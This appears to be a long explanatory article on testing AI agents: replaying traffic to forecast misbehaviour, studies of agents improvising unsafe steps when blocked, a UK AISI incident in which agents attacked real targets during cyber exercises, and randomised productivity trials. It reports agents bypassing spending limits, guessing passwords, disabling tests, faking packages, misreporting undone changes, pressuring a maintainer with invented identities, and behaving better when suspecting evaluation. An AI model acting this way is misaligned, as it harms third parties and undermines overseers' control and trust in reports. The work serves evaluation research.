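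A simulator that has to guess everything is easy to catch out, so OpenAI gave it four aids:

- The record of the original run, so that an identical command gets an identical result, including any temporary failure.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can actually run commands that need nothing from outside.
- A searchable collection of past tool calls and the responses to them.
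- Read-only access to network services, which lets the simulator look things up but not change them.

The original record becomes less useful as the new agent's actions diverge from the old one's. If the old refund agent never checked the courier's tracking page, the record doesn't contain what the page showed that day.

To test the simulator, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. They showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real ending and a simulated ending of the same task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, almost the 50% expected from guessing. When they replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4, the rates of misaligned behaviour were also close to those in the real traffic.

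A simulation can convince a judge that it is real and still be wrong. For example, a simulated payment system that reports success would look normal even if the real one would have timed out and left the agent to decide whether to pay again. The sample also included only tasks for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code. It may therefore be missing the tasks that are hardest to simulate, those that depended heavily on outside systems.

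### Forecasts for coding agents

OpenAI has used this kind of replay before several releases. A monitor reads each run, including the agent's written reasoning, and rates any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. A rating of 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Before GPT-5.5's release, the rate of such behaviour was 0.01% for both the old and new models.

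GPT-5.6 Sol provided a better test, because replay forecast that it would show more of this serious behaviour than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then monitored its employees' real use of the new model and saw increases of similar size. This is the best evidence so far that replay can forecast what agents do, but it is a single comparison without published rates for the real traffic. It also wasn't purely a forecast, because some of the openings came from employees' use of an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulated endings were also less convincing, and the judge took them for real 42% of the time.

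For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both the new model and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's runs received 34 flags for serious behaviour, compared with 73 for Sol's, a difference unlikely to be due to sampling chance. Milder problems also fell, from 19.5% of tasks with Sol to 13.6% with Astra, although Astra was flagged more often for searching for passwords and other credentials.

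However, Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra may therefore have behaved better because it suspected a test. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

That makes the sceptic's explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a model may suspect a test without writing that down. Because several different models had produced the original traffic, OpenAI gives more weight to the comparison of real and simulated endings, in which the judge picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time. But the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, so its difficulty in telling them apart doesn't show that Astra would struggle too. On a broader measure, which counts any reasoning about grading or monitoring, OpenAI found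 almost identical rates in real and replayed traffic.

Replayed traffic still seems to make models less suspicious than purpose-built tests do. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of runs in Apollo's scenarios, depending on how much reasoning the model did. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because of this awareness and the short time it had for testing.

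These results don't necessarily apply to ordinary customers. OpenAI's employees give Codex different tasks than a small shop would, and often set the model to a higher reasoning effort. OpenAI treats the forecasts mainly as a sign of the risk inside the company.

The monitor can underrate kinds of misbehaviour that its instructions don't mention. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI describes removing one kind at a time from the instructions to simulate a problem nobody had anticipated. The monitor still flagged 95% of the serious cases at level 2 or above, but it rated fewer than half of them at level 3, the level staff mainly review.

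### Replay with public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's traffic, but they can replay public conversations. WildChat contains a million chats from 2023 and 2024 by users who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, compared with 50% for random guessing.

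In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common problem from a very rare one, but not to detect a doubling in a problem's rate. Replaying the public chats elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate, although the chats predate the behaviour by more than a year.

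Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning, and some categories of behaviour depend on what the model knew when it answered. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as a fact.

Public chats are least useful for forecasting how agents will behave. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely connected with agent work, such as claiming to have finished a task, than in the others. This is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6 across the misalignment categories, most of which are these same six, so a few extreme errors may account for much of the difference. The weakness is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled chats contain no more than two user messages and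 3% contain only a greeting.

Companies can't share their users' conversations with one another, but public data allows comparisons between their models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked those models in nearly the same order. However, neither ranking has been compared with how all these models behave in use.

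The judge in this comparison was an OpenAI model, and some of the models it graded were also OpenAI's. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may have been "marking its own homework". They repeated the grading with o3 as the judge and got almost the same order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

### What replay can't forecast

Replay can only find behaviour that occurs in the sample. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000, and a disaster that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a million replays. Developers still need tests designed to provoke rare failures, even though a model may recognise that it is being tested.

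Replay is poor at forecasting how an agent will use a new ability, and a larger sample doesn't fix this. Customers who know that a shop's refund agent can't change a delivery address don't ask it to, so the shop's old conversations contain hardly any such requests. If the new version can change addresses, replay will show almost nothing about whether it lets thieves redirect parcels. The shop would have to write test cases for the new ability and then introduce it in stages.

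The method also depends on models that reason legibly. A grader can often tell a lie from a mistake only because the model's written reasoning contains the correct information. If future models leave that information out, replay could forecast a drop in dishonesty only because graders can identify fewer lies.

OpenAI chose the categories, wrote the graders' instructions, made the forecasts and checked them against data nobody else can see. It has been fairly open about the results. Williams and colleagues published the failed comparison with the previous rates, and they reported two errors, corrected after they saw the outcomes, that had made their method look better than it was. But readers know about those errors only because OpenAI disclosed them. An independent auditor could hold the frozen graders and run them on the traffic inside OpenAI's systems, so that no conversations would leave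 the company.

A company that runs its own agent is better placed to forecast its behaviour than an outside researcher, because it already has the conversations. The shop could take 2,000 recent requests, restore a copy of the order database to the time of each one, and run the old and new versions of its agent on every request. Including the old version doubles the number of runs, but it lets the shop measure how far the replay departs from what really happened.

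## Unsafe improvisation and whether tests reveal it

Replaying ordinary refund requests shows how an agent behaves when most of the work goes to plan, but some of the worst conduct by agents has occurred when they got stuck on a task. Suppose a shop's agent may pay refunds of up to £200 and must ask a manager about anything larger. The shop owes a customer £260 and no manager answers, so the agent pays her in two refunds of £130. She gets the right amount and has no complaint, but the agent has bypassed a limit that the shop set on purpose.

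Unsafe improvisation is a harmful or unauthorised step that an agent devises itself, without an attacker, to finish a legitimate task. In a payment task, a grader that compares the total paid with the amount owed would pass such a step if the two matched.

### Telling it apart from other failures

An agent can do similar damage for other reasons, which call for different tests and different remedies.

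| Failure | Example | How it differs from unsafe improvisation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | The agent misreads an order number and refunds the wrong person | The shop allows this kind of step, and the agent carried it out badly |
| Obedience to a harmful request | A member of staff tells the agent to send a refund to a friend's card | A person thought of the harmful step, and the task isn't legitimate |
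| Manipulation by an attacker | A customer hides instructions in a message, and the agent follows them | An outsider thought of the harmful step |
| Gaming a grader | The agent marks requests as resolved without settling them, because the shop counts resolved requests | The agent is working towards the score instead of the task |

In *SABER*, a benchmark for coding agents, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) similarly sort tasks by the cause of the harm. In some, an attacker has planted instructions in the project's files. Others test for unsafe improvisation, which the researchers call risky self-selection. These have no planted instructions, but the agent can choose between a safe way of doing the job and a dangerous one, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do. In the remaining tasks, the user asks for something reasonable that a note in the project shows to be dangerous.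 An agent that goes ahead has missed a warning, but it hasn't improvised, because the user asked for the step.

### Borderline cases

Permission to do a job doesn't include permission to use every means of doing it. For example, the refund agent might have to correct an address in the courier's system, find that its own login has expired, and come across a working password in an old staff note. Using the password is ordinary work if the shop left it there for this purpose. But if it's a manager's password and gives access to far more than the agent's own account does, using it is unsafe improvisation, even if the agent only corrects the address, because the shop has lost control over who can do what.

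Often nobody has recorded what a password is for. In that case the agent should ask what it is for, and a test should count asking as a correct answer. Before the run, evaluators also need to write down what they permit the agent to do, because afterwards they will be tempted to excuse a step they would not have permitted if it turned out well.

In the App Store study, an agent invented a phone number for Apple's form. This also fits the definition, although it did little harm, so evaluators have to rate severity separately.

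Actions based on false beliefs are harder to classify. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it open. Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation, which would make the attacks close to plain errors.

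Anthropic changed its mind after further experiments. Separate copies of Claude Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the rest of the run, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue. An agent's stated belief is therefore a poor test of whether it made an honest mistake. It seems better to ask what the evidence it had supported.

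The boundary between unsafe improvisation and gaming a grader is also blurred. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) gave agents software projects to set up, each of which needed a package that they had no legitimate way to get. Most of the agents wrote a fake package that let the project's tests pass. This is gaming a grader if the tests are only an exam, but it belongs in both categories if a colleague then builds on the set-up believing it works, because it has also harmed the colleague's legitimate work.

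### What provokes it

The most detailed experiment on the causes of unsafe improvisation suggests that obstacles lead to it. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 102 bug-fixing tasks that agents could solve and interfered with the agents' working environment in twelve ways. Six created obstacles that only outside help could remove, such as a source folder that the agent could read but not change. The other six blocked only the testing, cleared after a retry, or left the agent looking for a bug that was no longer there. Eight models attempted the tasks in a total of 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each.

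For each lasting obstacle, the researchers specified what an agent had to see before it could know that it needed help. With the locked folder, for example, the agent had to try an edit that was refused, then either check who owned the folder or fail to change the permissions. Agents gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of the runs with lasting obstacles, after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made an average of about 39 more tool calls, and 34% continued until they ran out of steps.

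Some of those later calls were attempts to guess passwords, read protected credentials or disable the project's tests. The researchers found at least one such unsafe request in 3.89% of the runs, and every one came after the agent had enough evidence that it was blocked. This is unlikely to be chance. The first 7.5 steps make up about 9% of even a run that uses all 80, so if the timing were random, some of the roughly 166 runs with unsafe requests should have had one that early. This suggests that agents turn to forbidden methods after the permitted ones fail.

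The 3.89% includes requests that the system refused, and it combines attempts to get credentials with test tampering, which is closer to gaming a grader. It is also an average over models with very different rates. Gemini 3.5 Flash made an unsafe request in 18.0% of its runs with lasting obstacles, compared with 4.2% for the next highest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.5 Flash accounted for more than half of the total.

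Chen and colleagues then repeated the runs, adding only a tool for handing the problem to a person. The share of runs with unsafe requests after sufficient evidence fell to 0.68% (29 runs, 24 of them by Gemini 3.5 Flash). The share that ran out of steps fell to 6.7%.

The tool may not account for all of the improvement. Agents could already end a run honestly by submitting their work as unverified, and the researchers added the tool together with instructions about when to ask for help. Telling agents that stopping is acceptable may matter as much as giving them a tool for it.

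Giving a model a way to stop can also lead it to give up too early. GPT-5.6 Terra gave up on nine tasks in which the fault would have cleared if it had tried again, and its success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. Some models hardly used the tool. The smaller of two Qwen models asked for help in only 19.7% of the runs where it needed to. In a separate test on other tasks, software that reminded this model of the evidence it had already seen raised its rate of asking for help from 16.3% to 42.5%.

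Matter's experiments suggest that a rule alone is not enough to stop agents from faking a missing package. Without a rule, one model faked the package in all 16 runs. It still did so in 15 of 24 runs when its instructions explicitly forbade it. Putting the rule in the project's documentation was less effective. In that setup, 21 of 24 runs produced a fake, partly because many agents never opened the file.

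When Matter built a simpler harness that combined a direct rule with a clear way to stop and report the problem, neither of two models faked the package in any of 16 runs. This is encouraging, but with only 16 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 17%. In one of the older harnesses, the same combination worked only after Matter also replaced instructions that heavily emphasized passing tests. A shop that forbids split refunds but counts every unresolved request as a failure may be giving its agent the same kind of conflicting instructions.

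### Reports from ordinary use

These experiments use obstacles that researchers designed, but users have reported similar behavior in their own work. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) collected 16,586 reports from the public issue trackers of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures during ordinary use. They rated 326 of them high or critical. The failures led to data loss in 170 cases and a security breach in 101.

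In one case that looks like unsafe improvisation, a developer told Claude to add new code to a live system without changing any existing code. Claude changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. Claude then reported that it had undone the change when it hadn't.

Other cases don't fit the definition. One agent set up an expensive database for a small development project without checking the price, and the developer found out six months later from a bill for $2,400 instead of about $30. This was an error, since nobody had forbidden the purchase and the agent wasn't working around an obstacle. So not all of the 547 failures were unsafe improvisation, although broken constraints, destructive operations and bypassed authorisation were among the most common types.

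Over 65% of the failures happened during bug fixing or during set-up and configuration. One possible reason is that both kinds of work regularly run into permission problems and missing software, as in the blocked-task experiments. Another is that developers may give agents these jobs most often. The study can't give a failure rate for any kind of work, because the total number of tasks and the number of unreported failures are unknown. It does show that serious harm happens without an attacker. Al Hasan and Biswas also reviewed 185 research papers and found little coverage of these patterns.

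SABER shows that tests of whether a model refuses harmful instructions can be a poor guide to how safely it acts as an agent. Its 716 tasks run in isolated copies of software projects where commands have real effects, and the grader examines both what the agent wrote and what it did to the project. Each of the 13 models committed a harmful violation in more than 54% of the tasks, and none completed more than 31.0% safely. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had complied with about 1% or less of the requests in two standard refusal tests. A model can refuse nearly all harmful requests and still choose a destructive command when a harmless request leaves the method open.

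Hu and colleagues put a hazard in every task, so the 54% figure can't be used to predict harm in deployment. The figure also combines risky self-selection with planted attacks and missed warnings. A company interested in unsafe improvisation would need the results for risky self-selection alone, and an estimate of how often that kind of choice comes up in its own work.

### No sabotage in April, an incident in July

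Two studies by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, seem at first to contradict each other. The earlier one, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and received work it might object to, such as making another model less inclined to preserve itself. The researchers looked for signs that the assistant was secretly doing the work badly.

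Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage in results published in April 2026. An automated grader flagged a small share of the runs, but human reviewers checked a sample of these and judged every run in it a false alarm. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, but they did so openly. Souly and colleagues called this initial evidence and warned that they had covered a limited set of situations, and that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident of not being caught.

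Three months later, agents in the institute's own cybersecurity tests acted against real people and organisations. The agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs by seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. A member of the public noticed the code was suspicious, and the maintainer refused it. The institute found no resulting harm.

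The July hacking exercise doesn't clearly refute the April case study. Neither Mythos 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol was among the four models in the case study, and hacking is a very different task from assisting with research. UK AISI had also deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. The public versions of the models have these filters.

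The two tests also covered nearly opposite faults. An agent that sabotages research works against its task, whereas the agents in July went much too far in trying to complete theirs. An agent that never worked against its task could pass every sabotage test and still do what Mythos 5 did. The April result was therefore not evidence about this kind of overreach, though a reader who saw only the words "no sabotage" might have taken it as general reassurance.

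Obstacles also seem to have contributed in July. In some runs, faulty instructions put the network needed for the intended solution out of bounds. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs where it received such instructions. But UK AISI notes that agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, because it had not seemed necessary.

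The frequency of unsanctioned actions is hard to generalise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports them in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the true rate could be from about 11% to 35%, but they weren't entirely independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

Anthropic's other incidents are stronger evidence that tests had missed something, because they involve Mythos 5, a model Anthropic had audited before release. Anthropic reports that its audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. None of its earlier cybersecurity tests had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the environment was real.

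After the incidents, Anthropic built such a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The audits had therefore missed the conduct because they did not include the situation in which it occurred, and a few dozen runs of the right test would have exposed it. That test is much easier to design once somebody knows what happened. Anthropic thinks its tests probably still have other gaps.

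### Replaying the incident

The institute investigated its own incident by rerunning parts of it in simulation. In long runs, a harness replaces the record of earlier work with a summary so that the model can keep going. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited that summary just before the attack on the software project and let the model continue, as described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Each edit added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise.

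With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers stopped and asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. About four edits were enough to make that the more common answer. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm, though for some of them the gap between what they said and what they did depended on how the researchers worded the question.

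An evaluator therefore can't find out what an agent will do by asking it what is right. A direct prohibition had much more effect than the evidence. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 continued in three of 25 runs, compared with 25 of 25 without it. That is still a poor result for such a clear instruction.

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, the researchers wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed, and ran eight models on them. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise and, for runs in which it did not, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning.

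| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical difficulties |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical difficulties |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
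| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical difficulties |

The two zeros at the bottom have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it judged the attack to be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly did so because the attack looked too difficult. GPT-5.5's rate might therefore rise if the attack became easier or the model more capable. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low, because about three quarters of its runs reached the limit on how much text the model could handle before they were due to end.

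The newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic partly credits better training, but UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer Claude models did so much more often. Both explanations could be partly right, and the published results don't separate them.

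UK AISI ran these exercises on GPT-6 Astra before its release, and its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models. This is the best sign so far that a test can reveal unsafe improvisation before deployment, though nobody has yet compared the result with Astra's behaviour in use.

In OpenAI's replay of its employees' coding tasks, by contrast, Astra had received fewer than half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results could be correct, because the replay sampled ordinary work, in which agents are probably not stuck most of the time, whereas every exercise began after a series of failures. A developer who had seen only the replay might have concluded that Astra was the safer model in all conditions.

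In 89% of the simulated runs, Astra's reasoning correctly described its tool results as fabricated, so the model might behave better on a real system. But Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad conduct seriously even when a model's output describes the situation as fake, because Mythos 5's output did the same while the model was targeting real people.

### The arithmetic of rare harms

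Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs, but even a clean record in a test of this size can't rule out an attack rate of about 1% by the usual 95% standard. If the runs are independent and the true rate is 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A 1% rate would mean 1,000 incidents in 100,000 tasks.

If no test run shows unsafe improvisation, the highest rate still consistent with that result is about 3 divided by the number of runs. Lowering that limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without unsafe improvisation. The limit is not an estimate of the true rate, which may well be far lower.

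The result is weaker still because the 300 runs were three attempts at each of 100 exercises. If the exercise alone determined whether the model attacked, the repeats would add no information and the ceiling would be about 3%. The actual ceiling is between 1% and 3%, and it applies only to exercises like these.

Evaluators can find many more incidents with the same number of runs by testing the situations that provoke the harm. Suppose the refund agent is blocked on 2% of requests and takes an unauthorised step in 5% of those. That is one request in 1,000, or 100 incidents in 100,000 requests. A test on 300 randomly chosen requests would include about six that block the agent and would have a 74% chance of finding no incidents. A test on 300 requests that block the agent would find about 15.

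A clean result would also be more informative. If the agent completed 300 independent blocked requests without an unauthorised step, the ceiling would be 1% of blocked requests. Blocked requests make up 2% of the shop's work, so the ceiling for this kind of harm would be 20 incidents in 100,000 requests instead of 1,000. The shop would need to know how often its agent gets stuck, and the test's obstacles would have to resemble the real ones. The calculation also covers only harm that obstacles provoke.

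A model that rarely causes harm on average can still cause it most of the time in a particular situation. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about four in 100,000. This rate is rough because the search missed some transcripts and many of the runs may never have had internet access. In the situation that Anthropic later recreated, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Users may run into such a situation more often than testers do.

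### Building a test that can find it

Earlier tests most clearly lacked blocked tasks, so the refund agent's test should include requests that it can't finish by itself, such as a £260 refund when no manager is available. It should also include some faults that clear after a retry, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect safety score by handing everything to staff.

The agent needs the same permissions in the test as it will have in the shop. If the test account can't issue a second payment, evaluators won't learn whether the agent would split a refund. They can grant these permissions without risking real money if the agent works on an isolated copy of the shop's systems. After the July incident, UK AISI decided to require staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. Evaluators can also detect a dangerous step without letting it succeed by recording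 attempts that the system refuses, as Chen and colleagues did.

A test needs to put a tempting shortcut within the agent's reach. Otherwise, a clean result may only mean that the agent couldn't find one, which probably explains part of GPT-5.5's zero. In the shop's test, the shortcut could be a manager's password in an old note or a refund form that accepts any amount below the limit. SABER's risky self-selection tasks likewise offer both a safe route and a dangerous one.

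The test should give the agent the same way to stop and ask for help as the deployment does. An agent that can't ask for help in the test will probably look more dangerous than it would in a shop where staff answer promptly, and one tested with a helpful manager will probably look safer than it would in a shop without one. The shop could measure how much of its safety depends on someone being there to answer by running the blocked requests both with and without a way to ask.

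A planted shortcut can only catch agents that take that shortcut, so somebody also has to read the logs of the blocked runs for steps that nobody planned for. In the opening example, the final records would show that the customer received exactly what the shop owed her, and only the log would show that the agent had split the payment to avoid asking.

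## Randomised trials of agents in ordinary work

A shop can learn from its logs how its agent settled a refund, but not what would have happened without the agent. Suppose the shop lets each support team choose whether to use the agent, and the teams using it settle 85% of refunds correctly while the others settle 78%. The agent may have caused the difference, but the best-organised teams may also have been the quickest to adopt it, and they might have reached 85% without it.

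In a randomised trial, a company picks at random which teams get the agent. Skill, enthusiasm and other unmeasured factors then differ between the two groups only by chance, so the teams without the agent show what would otherwise have happened. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the cause is the agent or something that came with it, such as extra training.

### Comparator, analysis and unit

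If a trial is meant to help people decide whether to use an agent, the control group should do whatever people would do without it, as in Bean and colleagues' trial of medical chat assistants.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes an eight-day trial in which a company randomly assigned customers to either a new support agent or its existing scripted bot, with about 17,500 conversations in each group. The share of conversations automated rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, while average satisfaction fell from 4.45 to 4.38. The trial showed that the new agent would save staff time compared with the old bot, but it did not test whether customers would have been happier with a person.

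Staff who have an agent won't always use it, so the shop can analyse the results in two ways. Analysis by assignment compares everyone who was given the agent, including those who didn't use it, with everyone who wasn't. Medical researchers call this intention to treat. Analysis of actual use covers only the requests the agent handled.

Suppose 60% of requests are easy and 40% are hard, and staff settle 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones correctly. The agent matches their accuracy on both kinds, but staff with access to it give it only the easy requests. Analysis by assignment correctly shows a success rate of 78% both with and without access to the agent. Analysis of actual use compares the agent's 90% with the 78% for staff without access, giving an apparent gain of 12 points even though the agent made no difference.

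Analysis by assignment, which counts everyone given a tool whether or not they use it, measures what a buyer gains by making the tool available. *Quantifying the Expectation–Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a trial of two AI scribes, Nabla and DAX, which listen to consultations and draft the notes. The trial involved 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles. Doctors used the scribes in only 30% to 34% of visits, and about 15% of those given one never used it. Nabla cut the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5%, while DAX had no significant effect.

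If Nabla saved time only in the visits where doctors used it, the saving there was roughly 30%. This is the complier effect, the effect on people who use the tool because the trial gave it to them. The margin of error grows in the same proportion, so the saving could be from about 6% to 54%. A hospital that can't make its doctors use the scribe should plan for the 9.5% saving. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating analysis by assignment as the main result and the complier effect as a check.

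Researchers also have to choose whether to randomise tasks, people or teams. Randomising tasks is the most precise, because the same person does some tasks with the agent and some without it, so differences in skill cancel out. But the estimate is biased if the agent also affects the control tasks. For example, if the agent handles a worker's routine refunds, the worker has more time for the others, so the control refunds improve too and the trial underestimates the benefit. Randomising people avoids this unless colleagues share work or advice, in which case researchers have to randomise teams.

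### METR's first trial with software developers

The best-known trial of AI tools in ordinary work found that they slowed people down (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR ran the trial with 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor that includes an agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

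Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, while outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%. After the study, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20%, so a company relying only on their reports would have wrongly concluded that AI sped up the work.

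Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. AI also seems to have helped less because the developers already knew their own projects so well. Becker and colleagues think it could still save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

The evidence for a slowdown is not especially strong. The confidence interval comes close to zero and implies a p-value of about 0.03, above the 0.005 threshold that the guidelines recommend for new claims about AI's effects. Developers also reported their own working times, although the researchers checked some of these against screen recordings.

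Some developers also didn't keep to their assignment. In the labelled recordings, developers didn't use AI in 16.4% of the cases where they were allowed to, and the researchers found three cases of forbidden use in 54 recordings. Since most developers complied, the effect of allowing AI is probably close to the effect of using it.

### How the second trial broke down

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (interval from 15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out no effect.

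METR doesn't trust either estimate, because the people and tasks that AI helped most were often missing from the data. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed to the refusals. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

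A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. Across all ten, AI saves 25% of the time. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial includes six tasks and finds a saving of about 8%. Randomisation makes the comparison fair only for the tasks submitted to the trial.

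Some developers also didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. A developer who ran two tasks side by side for two hours might record two hours for each, or four hours in total.

The reanalysis in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) gives some idea of how much these gaps could matter. TFD found an overall time saving of 6%, but 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save them at least an hour. The estimate rose to about 20% when TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped them more. TFD chose assumptions that favoured a large saving and does not present the 20% as a best guess.

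METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the new data suggest that more recent models speed developers up meaningfully. The claim is plausible, but it rests more on interviews and the likely direction of the bias than on the trial's estimates.

METR is considering randomising developers instead of tasks. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part, since half of the participants would have to give up AI altogether. The estimates would also be less precise.

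The first trial tested tools from early 2025 and the second tools from late 2025. Developers have since gained much more capable models, so neither trial measures the effect of current agents. The 19% slowdown is still a reason to be cautious about forecasts and self-reports.

### A customer service agent at Alibaba

Alibaba has tested an agent that talks to customers itself, whereas METR's developers used AI as a tool. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 17-day experiment in August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 customer service workers to supervise the agent and 345 to continue without it. The agent took only standard problems, which made up 5.8% of the study's 680,676 chats. Monitoring software passed a chat to the worker when the agent was stuck or the customer seemed annoyed, and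 workers could also take over at any time.

For these standard problems, the agent made chats 16.8% shorter but lowered customers' ratings by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. Only about 17% of chats in the study received a rating, though the share was similar in both groups. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within a week, a sign that it hadn't been solved, didn't change significantly.

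The workers who supervised the agent also did slightly better on the rest of their chats, switching away from them less often. These chats were 1.8% shorter and received ratings 0.091 points higher. If Alibaba had randomised chats instead of workers, the same people would have handled both groups of chats, and the trial would not have measured this benefit. Across all chats, average duration fell by 3.2%, with no significant change in ratings or repeat contacts.

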